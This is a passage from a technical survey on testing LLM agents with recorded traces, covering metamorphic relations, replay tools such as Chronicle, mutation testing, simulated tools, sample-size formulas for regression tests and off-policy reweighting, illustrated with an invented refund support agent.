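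Strict matching leaves few pairs. If two complaints about headphones have a 50% chance of agreeing on each of five independent facts, only one pair in 32 will agree on all five. The remaining pairs also over-represent common requests, since an unusual complaint may have no match. Pairs within one conversation have a different bias, because customers often rephrase a request after getting a bad answer. The violation rate among natural pairs therefore isn't the $q_{\text{true}}$ in the theorem, even if every verdict is correct.

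Comparing runs in pairs can also count the same run many times. Ten equivalent messages form 45 pairs. If the agent pays a refund in nine of the runs and refuses in the tenth, nine of the 45 pairs (20%) are violations. All nine include the tenth run, so the margin of error should be based on ten runs rather than 45 pairs.

Published methods that reuse existing data mostly avoid these problems by running the program themselves. The tool from Bayati Chaleshtari and colleagues collects source inputs by crawling a website or reading existing test scripts, then executes both the source and follow-up inputs. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) comes closer to offline analysis. It describes a method that searches logs from metamorphic tests for patterns in the inputs, outputs and violations that might explain why a relation failed. The follow-up runs had already happened when those logs were recorded. Neither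 method builds its pairs from ordinary customer traffic.

Natural pairs are probably most useful for finding candidates for live tests. A developer could read the two headphone traces, suspect that informal wording confuses the agent, and then run both messages several times on identical test data.

### How much two runs differ by chance

She needs several runs because the agent might have treated the messages differently even if their wording had no effect. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent pays a refund after the original message, and $p'$ the chance that it pays after the reworded one. If the runs are independent, the chance that exactly one of them ends in a refund is

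$$q = p(1-p') + p'(1-p).$$

If both chances are 95%, the wording makes no difference, but $q$ is still 9.5%, so almost one pair in ten violates the relation. The theorem's estimate of $q$ would be unbiased, but a team might mistake it for the effect of wording.

To separate the two, the team also has to run each message more than once. Suppose the agent pays 95% of the time after the original message but only 75% of the time after the reworded one:

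| Pair of runs | Chance of different outcomes |
|---|---|
| Original message twice | 9.5% |
| Reworded message twice | 37.5% |
| One run of each | 27.5% |

Subtracting only the original message's 9.5% leaves 18 percentage points, but much of that comes from the agent being less consistent on the reworded message. The fairer baseline is the average of the two same-message rates, 23.5%, which leaves four points. In general,

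$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p) + 2p'(1-p')\big] = (p-p')^2.$$

The refund rate drops by 20 points, but the excess in violations is only the square of that drop, 4% (0.2² = 0.04). With repeated runs, comparing how often the agent pays after each message is therefore usually better than counting pairs that disagree. The advantage of counting disagreements is that it can still detect an effect when rewording makes refunds more likely for some complaints and less likely for others. The overall refund rates may then be equal, but the squared differences don't cancel.

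The comparison should use the agent's actions rather than its text. Yagubyan's experiment showed that final answers to the same input rarely match word for word, so a relation requiring identical text would fail for nearly every pair of runs.

Bhardwaj allows for some chance variation by requiring noise robustness to hold only "with high probability" and by treating a rise in a relation's violation rate above a tolerance as evidence of regression. But the rate can also rise when an agent improves. If the agent used to refuse every valid refund of a certain type and now pays half of them, the share of equivalent message pairs that get different decisions goes from 0% to 50%.

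### Violations and false alarms in large experiments

The largest experiment of this kind on language models tested single model calls, not agents. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and applied 36 of them to a 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old models. The models answered questions about a text, judged whether one statement follows from another, rated sentiment and identified how two things are related. Across 561,267 groups of related inputs, the average violation rate was 18%, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%.

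One of the 36 relations makes no change to the input, so it measures chance variation directly:

| Change to the input | Groups | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11,206 | 10% |
| Different capitalisation | 23,256 | 10% |
| Extra words | 11,216 | 17% |
| Paraphrase | 23,262 | 17% |
| Synonyms | 24,175 | 19% |
| Misspelled words | 24,217 | 20% |

Models failed to give equivalent answers to identical inputs in 10% of cases. Chance could therefore explain more than half of the 17% violation rate after adding words, and capitalisation may have had no effect. These comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks varies between rows, although the rows for no change and extra words cover the same four tasks with almost the same number of groups.

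Cho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern. They took 99,099 groups that had violated a relation and ran them nine more times. Counting the original run, 62% failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time. If a model guesses on a yes-or-no question, two guesses disagree half the time, so five or six failures out of ten would be unsurprising, though ten would be very unlikely. Repeating each input separately would show whether the change in wording matters, which repeating the pair does not.

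People also reviewed more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% of them to be real faults. A violation caused by chance can still be a real fault, because if a model gives two different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

The most common source of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which even a person might not understand. Other false alarms came from the program that compared answers, which in question answering often did not match "unknown" with a longer statement of ignorance. According to the *LLMORPH* paper, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. A team should therefore read a sample of violations for each relation before relying on its violation rate.

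Passing a metamorphic test is weak evidence that an answer is right. In about 27% of the groups, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the answer to the source input was wrong. Similarly, a support agent that refuses every refund would pass every test that only rephrases the customer's request.

In his *IEEE Computer* column *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) recommends starting with five to ten metamorphic relations that suit the system and running them whenever the model or prompt changes. He lists relations for agents among the open problems.

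### Comparing what the agent changed

Agents are easier to check than models that only write text, because a program can compare what they did. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines relations on end states, the data that remain after a run. If a user asks an agent to book a meeting called "Review" for 9:00 on 1 January 2026, any rewording of that request should produce the same calendar entry. The agent may call different tools or write a different reply, but the test compares only the end states and so avoids comparing texts, which is unreliable.

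The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Lighter changes to the instructions include synonyms, other date formats and a different order of requirements. Heavier changes add paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Two agent designs attempted each task twice at every level of change, both with and without simulated tool failures. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.88% with the original instructions to 88.12% with the heavier changes, where GPT-4o's rate was 88.75%.

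For Gemini, that is a rise from five failures in 160 runs to 19. The rise is probably too large to be chance if the runs are independent, but each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so a few fragile tasks could be responsible for much of it. Some changes, such as a correction partway through, may also have made the task harder instead of just rewording it, so an agent that struggles with them isn't necessarily sensitive to phrasing.

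Gupta's checkers have the correct end state for each task, so they can mark each run as right or wrong without comparing it to another run. His results are best read as success rates under different wordings, which need no metamorphic relation. Comparing the end states of paired runs directly would extend the method to tasks with no known correct result. For stored pairs, this requires traces that record the relevant data before and after each run, and a way to ignore expected differences such as order numbers.

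## Which changes can be tested by replaying recorded responses through new code?

A checker that reads a trace can evaluate what an old version of the agent did, but finding out what new code would do requires running it. Replay runs the agent's code with some or all of the model and tool responses taken from a recorded trace. Which parts run and which come from the trace determine what replay can test and how much it costs.

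### Four kinds of replay

Developers call a stand-in that returns a prepared response a stub. For the invented refund run, whose four model calls cost 2.2 cents, the main kinds of replay compare as follows:

| Kind | What runs | What comes from the record | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | The code around the model and the tools | All model and tool responses | $0 |
| Cut-point replay with the model stubbed | That code and the chosen tools | All model responses and the other tools' results | $0 |
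| Recorded tool results, new model | That code and the model | Tool results | About $0.022 |
| Live re-run | Everything | Only the customer's message | About $0.022 |

Full replay tests the code between the calls, such as the code that reads the model's tool requests. Suppose a developer rewrites that code and it now turns $59.00 into $5,900. In a full replay of the refund trace, the stub for `issue_refund` would receive the wrong amount, and a check on its arguments would fail.

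Full replay can't test a new prompt or model, because the stub returns the old model's answer whatever the prompt contains. The documentation of TracePact, an open-source tool for testing agents' tool calls, misleadingly recommends replay for detecting drift caused by changes to prompts, models and tool descriptions, but a replay would return the old responses after any of those changes. TracePact's own example of catching a bad prompt change records a second live run and compares it with the first. That can work, but it uses tokens, and two single runs may differ by chance.

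Tools use similar names for different kinds of replay. NovaFabric, the recorder by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, has five replay modes, three of which don't run the agent's code. "Forensic" replay displays the record, "semantic" replay scores the recorded responses by how similar their text is, and "exact" replay reports whether the record has what an exact repeat would need, such as a random seed for every model call. "Mocked" replay reruns the original command with recorded model responses and recorded results for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. Replaying those tool results fails if the recorder kept only a short fingerprint of each one instead of the full result.

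The fifth mode, "intervention", is experimental and lets a developer replace a response. A replaced model response reaches the running agent, but a replaced tool result changes only the output file. So a developer can't use this mode to test how the agent would react if `lookup_order` returned a different price.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) uses "mock replay" to mean running a new model or prompt on an old case with the recorded tool results. In its example, an agent diagnosing a database failure ruled out a network problem, found that one server had stopped accepting connections, and traced the fault to a lack of memory. A mock replay would give a newer model the same tool results and compare its conclusions with the old ones at each step. This avoids live calls to the database tools but still requires calls to the model, although the paper advertises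 "zero live API calls". Vispute and Kadam plan to test the method on 50 incidents and have no results yet.

For the support agent, this kind of replay saves no tokens, since the whole 2.2 cents is spent on model calls. It is still useful because nobody receives a second refund, and because both versions work with the same order data, so a change in the data can't explain any difference in their behavior.

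A team can save tokens by testing one decision at a time. It could combine the new prompt with the recorded messages and tool results from steps 1 and 2, then run only the third model call, which decides the refund. Repeating that call 100 times would cost about $0.60, compared with $2.20 for 100 full runs. The test stops before the agent needs a tool result that nobody recorded, but it covers only situations that the old version reached.

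### Testing a refund cap with Chronicle

Chronicle, the system by Chawla and Koul, adapts a testing method from Temporal, a system for running long business processes. Temporal's tests run changed code against a recorded history of events. Chronicle records an agent at its boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. A developer marks each boundary with a line of code. Each time the agent crosses one, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers crossings with the same name in order, so three model calls in a loop become `agent[1]`, `agent[2]` and `agent[3]`.

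To replay a run, the developer chooses which boundary crossings run live with new code. Chronicle returns recorded outputs for the others in order, so the third crossing of a boundary gets the third recorded output.

One incident in Chronicle's benchmark is a refund whose size came from the order number. In the running example, the agent would refund $4,417 for the headphones in order 4417. Suppose the shop responds by adding a cap to the code of `issue_refund`:

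```
if amount > 100:
    return {"status": "refused"}
```

The developer can test the cap on the recorded run:

| Crossing | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | Record | Look up order 4417 |
| `lookup_order[1]` | Record | Headphones, $59.00 |
| `agent[2]` | Record | Check the refund policy |
| `check_policy[1]` | Record | Refund allowed, up to $100 |
| `agent[3]` | Record | Refund $4,417 |
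| `issue_refund[1]` | Live, new code | Refused |
| `agent[4]` | Record or live | Reply to the customer |

The test requires `issue_refund` to reject the payment, so it fails with the old code and passes with the new. It should use a test copy of the payment system, because the old code would otherwise pay out a real $4,417.

If the final reply is replayed from the recording, the agent tells the customer about a $4,417 refund that the tool has just refused. If the model runs live, it can respond to the refusal, but the call uses tokens and the reply can vary. The model might also make another tool call, such as a refund of $59. A test of the cap alone can ignore what the model does after the refusal and check only what the tool did.

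Chronicle stops the replay with an error if the agent crosses a stubbed boundary more or fewer times than in the recording. For example, if new code checks the policy twice, there is no second recorded result to return. This check only counts crossings of each name, so the replay would continue if new code checked the policy before looking up the order. Chronicle also finds recorded outputs by name and number, so a stubbed `check_policy` would return the old answer even if the new code gave it a different reason for the refund.

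### Six incidents and 192 planted faults

Chawla and Koul built six incidents to test the method. Besides the refund, they include an email to too many people, a deleted production file and a share order in which the agent sold about $190,000 of shares when the request was for about $1,000. For each incident they compared cut-point replay with a test that stubs every boundary:

| Tool code | Cut-point replay | Every boundary stubbed |
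|---|---|---|
| Faulty original | Fails in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |
| Fixed | Passes in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |
| Fixed, with a harmless edit | Passes in all 6 | Fails in all 6 |

When a test stubs every boundary, the tool's code never runs, so the test receives the recorded unsafe result whether or not the developer has fixed the tool.

Chawla and Koul point out that they wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the results confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how many faults it would find in practice. The agents also used simulated models with fixed responses. In the cut-point tests, the second of each agent's two model calls ran live against the simulated model. With a real model, that call would cost money in every test unless the developer stubbed it too, which Chronicle allows.

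In a second experiment, Chawla and Koul used mutation testing. They made 192 slightly altered copies (mutants) of the fixed tools by changing comparisons, logical operators and constants, then counted how many the tests caught. Stubbing every boundary caught none of them, and cut-point replay caught 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded inputs, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed only parts of the output that the tests ignore, such as a status label.

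Cut-point replay therefore killed 27% of all the mutants, or 62% of the 82 that changed the tool's behaviour on the recorded input. It caught every mutant that let the recorded unsafe action through. Some mutants of the refund cap show how much this can miss:

| Condition for refusing | Recorded refund of $4,417 | Does the test catch the mutant? |
|---|---|---|
| `amount < 100` | Paid | Yes |
| `amount >= 100` | Refused | No |
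| `amount > 4000` | Refused | No |
| `amount > 10` | Refused | No |

The last two mutants would be serious faults because one allows wrong refunds of up to $4,000 and the other blocks the valid $59 refund. Replaying the ordinary $59 trace would catch the one that blocks the refund. A developer can catch the other mutants by calling `issue_refund` with $100 and $100.01 in a unit test, which needs no trace.

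Recorded calls are more useful for estimating how a change would affect real customers. The shop could run the new tool on every refund call in the trace store and count how many past refunds the cap would have blocked. This assumes the agent would have requested the same refunds with the cap in place.

Chronicle doesn't yet support parallel tool calls. It also can't reproduce an error that a stubbed tool raised in the original run, so a test can't use a recorded `lookup_order` failure to check how new code handles that error. Replay is also unreliable when a tool depends on something outside its recorded input, such as the time or a database. None of the six agents in the experiment loops, retries or passes work to another agent, so the experiment doesn't show how often changes to more complicated agents would break replay.

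### Which mutants need live runs?

Although Bhardwaj lists mutation testing as partly offline, his own mutants need live runs. He defines twelve types in four groups:

- **Prompt:** replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, insert irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
- **Tools:** remove a tool, reorder the list of tools or make a tool's description misleading.
- **Model:** switch to a similar model or to an older or weaker one.
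- **Context:** shorten the input, add irrelevant documents or reorder its parts.

All twelve change either what the model reads or which model reads it, so recorded model responses can't reveal their effect. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as killed if its runs lead to a different verdict, a significantly different pass rate or a significantly different distribution of outputs. The mutation score is then

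$$\text{MS} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}},$$

where an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original agent. A trace store can supply the original agent's runs but not the mutants' runs. His table describes the soundness of mutation testing as "Evaluator only", which probably means that code can judge the mutants' runs for free once they exist.

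Running one mutant of each type 100 times on each of 50 scenarios would take 60,000 runs. They would cost $1,320 for the invented support agent, or $300,000 to $900,000 at $5 to $15 a run. Bhardwaj proposes using only 30% of the mutation types and stopping each comparison as soon as the result is clear, to cut the number of runs by 85%. The remaining 9,000 runs would cost $198 for the support agent, or $45,000 to $135,000 at the higher prices. His experiments include 750 trials for mutation analysis, but he doesn't report a mutation score.

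He also derives a lower bound on the chance that a test suite with mutation score $\tau$ detects a real regression of size $\delta$:

$$\tau\,(1-e^{-\delta/\delta_0}).$$

The scale $\delta_0$ depends on how much a typical mutation changes the agent's behaviour, which a team could measure only with live runs. The bound also assumes that tests that catch simple faults will catch complex ones.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) gives a better idea of the cost. Kahani and Bagherzadeh made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems, with changes such as removing a handoff between agents, clearing an agent's instructions, or giving an agent access to a forbidden tool. To save money, they reused the original systems' runs for every mutant and ran each mutant only on tests related to the change, three times per test. The study still took 29,601 agent runs,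 or about 27 per mutant.

Clearing an agent's instructions produced 47 mutants, and 37 of them changed the outcome or the sequence of steps in at least one test. A test suite that imitates developers' quick checks caught only 38% of those 37. Comparing the systems' lists of agents, tools and permissions would have caught none, because clearing the instructions doesn't change those lists.

Some of the kills may be due to chance. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a mutant as killed if at least two of its three runs on a test differ from the original agent's usual behaviour. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, it would have about a 10% chance of being counted as killed on any one test, and about a 42% chance of being counted as killed on at least one of five independent tests.

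Faults in deterministic code are much cheaper to test. Developers can insert them in a tool and use cut-point replay, as Chawla and Koul did, or insert them in the code between calls and use full replay.

A team can also edit stored traces to find out whether its checkers notice faults. The original refund trace could produce these tests:

| Edit to the trace | Rule that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the call to `lookup_order` and its result | The agent looks up an order before refunding it |
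| Change the refund from $59 to $95 | The refund is no larger than the price |
| Change the order number in the refund call | The agent refunds the order it looked up |
| Change the amount in the final reply to $95 | The reply matches the refund |

Harmless edits can also show that a checker is too strict, for example if it fails a run because the refund has a different reference number. Editing traces is the only kind of agent mutation testing that needs just stored traces and a checker, but it tests only the checker. Even a perfect checker won't find an overpayment if no test input leads the agent to overpay.

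### When the new version makes an unrecorded call

Replay fails when the agent needs a response that isn't in the record. For example, a new model might give `check_policy` the reason "defective" where the old one wrote "damaged". *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, has a large store of saved tool responses but reports that small differences in arguments still made some misses unavoidable. If each call has a 90% chance of matching the record exactly, only about 35% of ten-call runs will have every response they need.

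The safest option is to stop the replay, as NovaFabric's mocked replay does by default if a call has no recorded response or a recorded response goes unused. A replay that fails this way can't show whether the new version is worse, so a team should count it as inconclusive instead of discarding it. The replays that finish are the ones in which the new version behaved like the old one, so their results alone would make the two versions look more similar than they are.

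Calling the real tool gives a real response, but it may change something or return data that has changed since the recording. In NovaFabric, the operator gives separate permissions for live calls that only read data, calls that change it and calls whose effects are unknown. NovaFabric puts every MCP tool in the unknown group, so looking up an order requires the same permission as paying a refund. Running the tool on a test copy of the shop's data avoids most of these problems.

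A simulator can also reuse the result of a similar call. The one in *Firefly* (2026) first looks for an exact match. If it finds none, a model compares the new call with the most similar recorded ones and can reuse a result if it judges two calls equivalent, for example when they differ only in the plural form of a search term. If no recorded call applies, the agent receives an error. 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs.

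That figure doesn't measure how many responses were right, because a copied output may belong to a slightly different call. If the shop's policy treats "defective" and "damaged" goods differently, reusing the old result would be a mistake. The error message keeps invented data out of the run, but it puts the new version at a disadvantage whenever it departs from the old path, because the real tool might have returned a result.

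The last option is to have a model invent the response. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) describes a system that looks for a saved response first, then tries the real tool, and uses a model only if neither is available. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the simulating model receives the tool's format, the arguments, the conversation so far and the current state of an invented scenario. It returns a result and, if necessary, an updated state. In *GroupTravelBench*, the model also receives up to eight similar recorded calls as examples. The benchmark stores the invented responses separately so that nobody mistakes them for real ones.

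### How often simulated tools are wrong

Simulators' measured error rates vary widely. In stress tests for *SynthTools* (2025), an automatic check judged 94% of simulated responses to be correct. At that rate, about 54% of runs with ten calls would contain no simulator errors, if errors are independent. In 58.3% of the mistakes, the simulator returned an error for a valid call, which could make a good agent appear to fail.

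*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with real ones started in the same state. A basic simulator had an F1 score of only 53.3%, where 100% would mean no false positives or false negatives. It often rejected valid but complicated calls by applying restrictions that the real tools don't have. The paper's own simulator, which runs as code, did significantly better.

These errors don't always change the verdict on a run. In tests for *Gecko* (2026), an LLM judge recognised 87.5% of failures whether the agent used real or simulated tools, but the share of successes it recognised fell from 96.7% with real tools to 91.3% with simulated ones. That difference of about five percentage points is still large for a team that wants to detect a drop of two or three.

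Tools that change data are the hardest to simulate. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the data before a call, the call itself and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The models got the resulting data right 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but were completely right only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. The range was 36% to 72% for calls that made a single change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that made five.

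The test was strict because one wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields, such as the time of execution, were impossible to predict. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also ran without extended reasoning, so newer models or ones that reason first may do better. But the test was easy in other ways. Each call started from the correct data, so errors couldn't build up over a run. The models also had the tool's code, which a simulator for an outside company's tool usually wouldn't have.

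Wrong data can be hard to notice because the reply often looks right. For four of the models, when a call made at least three changes and the predicted data were wrong, the reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases. A simulated `issue_refund` could return "processed" but leave the order marked as unpaid. If the agent then looked up the order again, it might issue a second refund, and the test would record the simulator's error as the agent's. When a team has the tool's code, running it on test data is safer than having a model predict the result.

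If a new prompt makes the agent ask the customer whether the headphones were damaged in the post, the old trace contains no answer. A model can play the customer and supply one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulated customers gave more information up front than the people did and objected less when a conversation went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that handles a simulated customer well may still have trouble with a real one.

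## Why does detecting a regression need live runs of the new version?

Suppose the shop adds a sentence to the support agent's prompt asking for shorter replies. Its trace store holds 2,000 runs with the old prompt and none with the new one. The new version might still handle 90% of requests correctly, or it might handle only 80%. The store is identical in both cases, so a test that reads only the store is equally likely to raise an alarm in both. If it raises false alarms on 5% of harmless changes, it also catches only 5% of harmful ones. More old traces would give a more precise estimate of the old version's success rate, but no information about the new version's.

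Bhardwaj reaches the same conclusion in the last part of Theorem 7.3, but adds that a team can reuse the baseline's traces and run only the candidate live. According to his proof, this halves the cost of live runs.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Bhardwaj's regression test compares the share of successful runs in the two versions. It starts from the assumption that the candidate is at least as good as the baseline, and calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a drop as large as the observed one if the versions were equally good. The team chooses three numbers: the significance level $\alpha$ (how often it accepts a false alarm), the power $1-\beta$ (how often it wants to catch a real drop) and $\delta$ (the smallest drop that matters). The verdict is then:

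| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fail | The p-value is below $\alpha$, and the observed rates differ by at least $\delta$ |
| Pass | The p-value is at least $\alpha$, and the test had enough runs to reach the chosen power |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

If $p_b$ and $p_c$ are the true success rates of the baseline and the candidate, the number of runs needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)\big]}{\delta^2}.$$

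The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided significance level of 5% they add 1.645, and for 90% power 1.282. To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, a team therefore needs

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(0.09+0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 215$$

runs of each version, or 430 in total. Smaller drops take far more runs, because $\delta$ is squared. A fall from 90% to 85% takes 746 runs per version, and a fall to 88% takes 4,188. With only 215 runs per version, a five-point drop would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time.

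Bhardwaj's conditions for "fail" contradict his Theorem 3.2, which states that with this many runs, the test returns "fail" at least 90% of the time when the success rate has dropped by $\delta$. If the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will be below ten points about half the time, and the second condition for "fail" then isn't met. With 215 runs per version, the verdict would be "fail" in about 50% of cases, "inconclusive" in 40% and "pass" in 10%. More runs wouldn't raise the 50% figure. A team can avoid the problem by setting the threshold for "fail" below the drop it uses to choose the number of runs. For example, it could choose the number of runs for a ten-point drop but return "fail" for any significant drop of at least five points.

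The report's cost estimates assume about 100 runs per scenario, not 215. About 100 runs are enough to test whether one version meets a fixed requirement. For example, testing whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time, when the alternative is 80%, takes about 102 runs at the same error rates. Comparing two versions takes more runs because the baseline's measured success rate also has sampling error. Bhardwaj's formula for the fixed requirement doesn't produce his number. As printed, it gives 190 because it includes a factor of two that belongs in a comparison of two versions. Without that factor it gives 95, while the text says about 100 in one place and 109 in another.

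The difference matters for the budget. His example of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $110 for the invented support agent. With 215 runs per scenario, testing the candidate alone would take 10,750 runs and cost about $237. For an agent that costs $5 to $15 a run, those runs would cost $54,000 to $161,000, even if the baseline's traces were free.

Testing many scenarios separately also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 50 independent tests at the 5% level have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which in this case requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.001. If only one scenario has become worse, by ten points, detecting that drop with 90% power takes about 478 runs per version.

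### Reusing the baseline's traces

The two versions don't need equal numbers of runs. With $n_b$ baseline runs and $n_c$ candidate runs, the requirement is

$$\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c} \le \frac{\delta^2}{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}.$$

A stored baseline of 215 traces removes half of the 430 live runs, as Bhardwaj says. A larger one saves more, but only up to a point:

| Stored baseline traces | Live runs of the candidate |
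|---|---|
| 100 | 598 |
| 500 | 162 |
| 2,000 | 143 |
| Unlimited | 138 |

The new version needs at least 138 runs, however well the team knows the old version's performance, because the new version's results vary by chance. A team with only 100 stored traces would do better to run the old version another 115 times, which brings the total live runs of both versions to 330.

These numbers assume independent traces. If the 2,000 traces came from 100 business customers, with 20 traces each and the same correlation as in the earlier example, they would provide only as much information as about 190 independent traces. The candidate would then need about 230 live runs instead of 143.

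The two versions must also be compared on the same mix of requests. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones. If customers send four easy requests for every hard one, its success rate in the store is 90%. If the team's test suite is half easy and half hard, the same agent scores 82.5% on it, so an unchanged candidate would seem to have lost 7.5 points. Running the candidate on a random sample of the recorded requests avoids this, as long as the team has test data that match the state of each order when the request was made.

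An old baseline can mislead even when the inputs match. The shop may have changed a tool, customers may have started asking for different things, or the provider may have updated the model. Suppose the old version succeeded 90% of the time in October but would succeed only 85% of the time today. A candidate that succeeds 85% of the time is no worse, yet comparing 143 live runs of it with 2,000 stored traces from October would show a statistically significant drop about half the time. Conversely, if a more reliable `lookup_order` would have raised the old version to 95%, a candidate at 90% would look unchanged although it is five points worse.

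Checking whether the old version has drifted down by five points since October would take about 517 new runs of it. That is more than the 430 runs the team would need to test both versions side by side for a ten-point drop. A stored baseline therefore saves the most runs when it is recent and nothing else has changed.

Bhardwaj also proposes using old results as evidence about the new version itself. His sequential test keeps a running total of the evidence, which normally starts at zero. At the error rates used above, the agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. His "warm start" instead begins the total at the value implied by earlier runs. When the test compares success rates of 90% and 80%, each earlier success contributes −0.118, so 20 successes in a row contribute −2.36. The new version would then pass without being run, even if it would fail every request.

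His guarantee of the test's error rates excludes this case only by assuming that the old results come from the same version, or from one whose success rate is within $\delta/2$ of the new version's. But the test is supposed to determine whether the success rate has changed.

### Estimating the new version by reweighting old traces

The most serious attempt to avoid live runs is the reweighting mentioned earlier, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new version would have been more likely to produce. Reinforcement learning researchers use it for off-policy evaluation.

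Suppose 100 customers complained about damaged goods. The old version refunded 90 of them, which resolved 72 complaints, and escalated the other 10, which resolved 6. Its success rate was 78%. A new version would refund half of such complaints and escalate the other half. Each recorded refund then gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$, and each escalation a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The estimated success rate of the new version is

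$$\frac{72 \times 0.56 + 6 \times 5}{100} \approx 70\%,$$

so the old traces predict a drop of eight points. The prediction is fragile, though. If one more escalation had succeeded, the estimate would have been 75%.

For a run with $m$ steps, the weight is a product over all of them:

$$W(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ and $\pi_c$ are the probabilities that the baseline and the candidate would take action $a_t$ after the history $h_t$. The formula omits the tools because they respond to a given call the same way whichever version makes it.

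The method needs both sets of probabilities. Ordinary traces record which action the old version took but not how likely that action was. To get the candidate's probabilities, its model must be run on every recorded step, so even this method needs new model calls. Many providers don't return such probabilities.

Recomputing the probabilities later isn't reliable either. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fed recorded answers back through language models to recover their probabilities. One test used a clone of the original system, so all the weights should have been equal. Instead, they varied so much that the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative, was only 26% of the actual number.

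The old version must also have had some chance of taking every action the new version would take. If the shop adds an `offer_discount` tool, no old trace shows what happens when the agent uses it, and weighting the old traces can't make up for that. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes the same problem with a variant that weights individual situations and actions instead of whole runs. If the old version never took an action in some situation, collecting more of its traces doesn't guarantee that the estimate approaches the right answer.

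Long runs make the problem worse. If the new version repeats each recorded step with a probability of 0.9, it follows a whole 20-step trace only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$) and a 50-step trace only 0.5% of the time. Weights compound in a similar way. If the old version chooses between two actions 90% and 10% of the time at every step, and the new version chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, then 1,000 old traces are worth about 122 equally weighted ones for 20-step runs and about five for 50-step runs.

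Landesberg and Narayan tested reweighting on single answers, which should be easier than whole agent runs. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and five systems, including one with a different prompt and one made deliberately unhelpful. Reweighting old answers ranked pairs of systems correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but ranking accuracy rose only to 47%. Generating new answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked pairs correctly 94% of the time.

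They attribute the failure to poor coverage. Only 19% to 49% of the old answers were typical of what the new systems would write. They recommend against relying on logs when that share is below 70%, a level that only near-clones reached among their systems. But poor coverage may not fully explain the failure. In their formula, coverage that low raises the standard error by a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.1, but they report a 24- to 61-fold loss of precision. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from another term, which measures how differently the systems write even within the range of typical answers.

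*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* compares several estimators on four benchmarks, including online shopping and household tasks in a text-based world. The likelihood ratios between the old and new agents spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain reweighting had an average rank correlation of −0.61, on a scale where 1 means the estimator ordered the agents perfectly and −1 means it reversed the order. Dividing by the total weight raised the average to 0.48, but on long runs a single trace could dominate the result, and some of the positive correlations came from numerical rounding. Both methods also relied on the old model's token probabilities, which few teams would have.

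The paper's own method did much better, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. It trains a simulator of the environment on old traces and lets the new agent act in it. This avoids using the real environment but still runs the new agent's model at every step. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't have when they rent a model from a provider.

The ranking task was also easier than detecting a regression. In five of the six comparisons, the estimator had to rank five variants of one agent, in which random actions replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agent's own. A method could rank all five correctly without estimating success rates accurately enough to tell 90% from 80%.

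### Scoring the new version on recorded steps

Many developers of web and phone agents use a simpler method. They show the new model a recorded situation, such as a screenshot and the steps so far, and check whether it chooses the recorded action. They describe this as offline evaluation because no website or phone has to run, but it still needs a new model call at every step. It also assumes the new agent would have reached the recorded situations.

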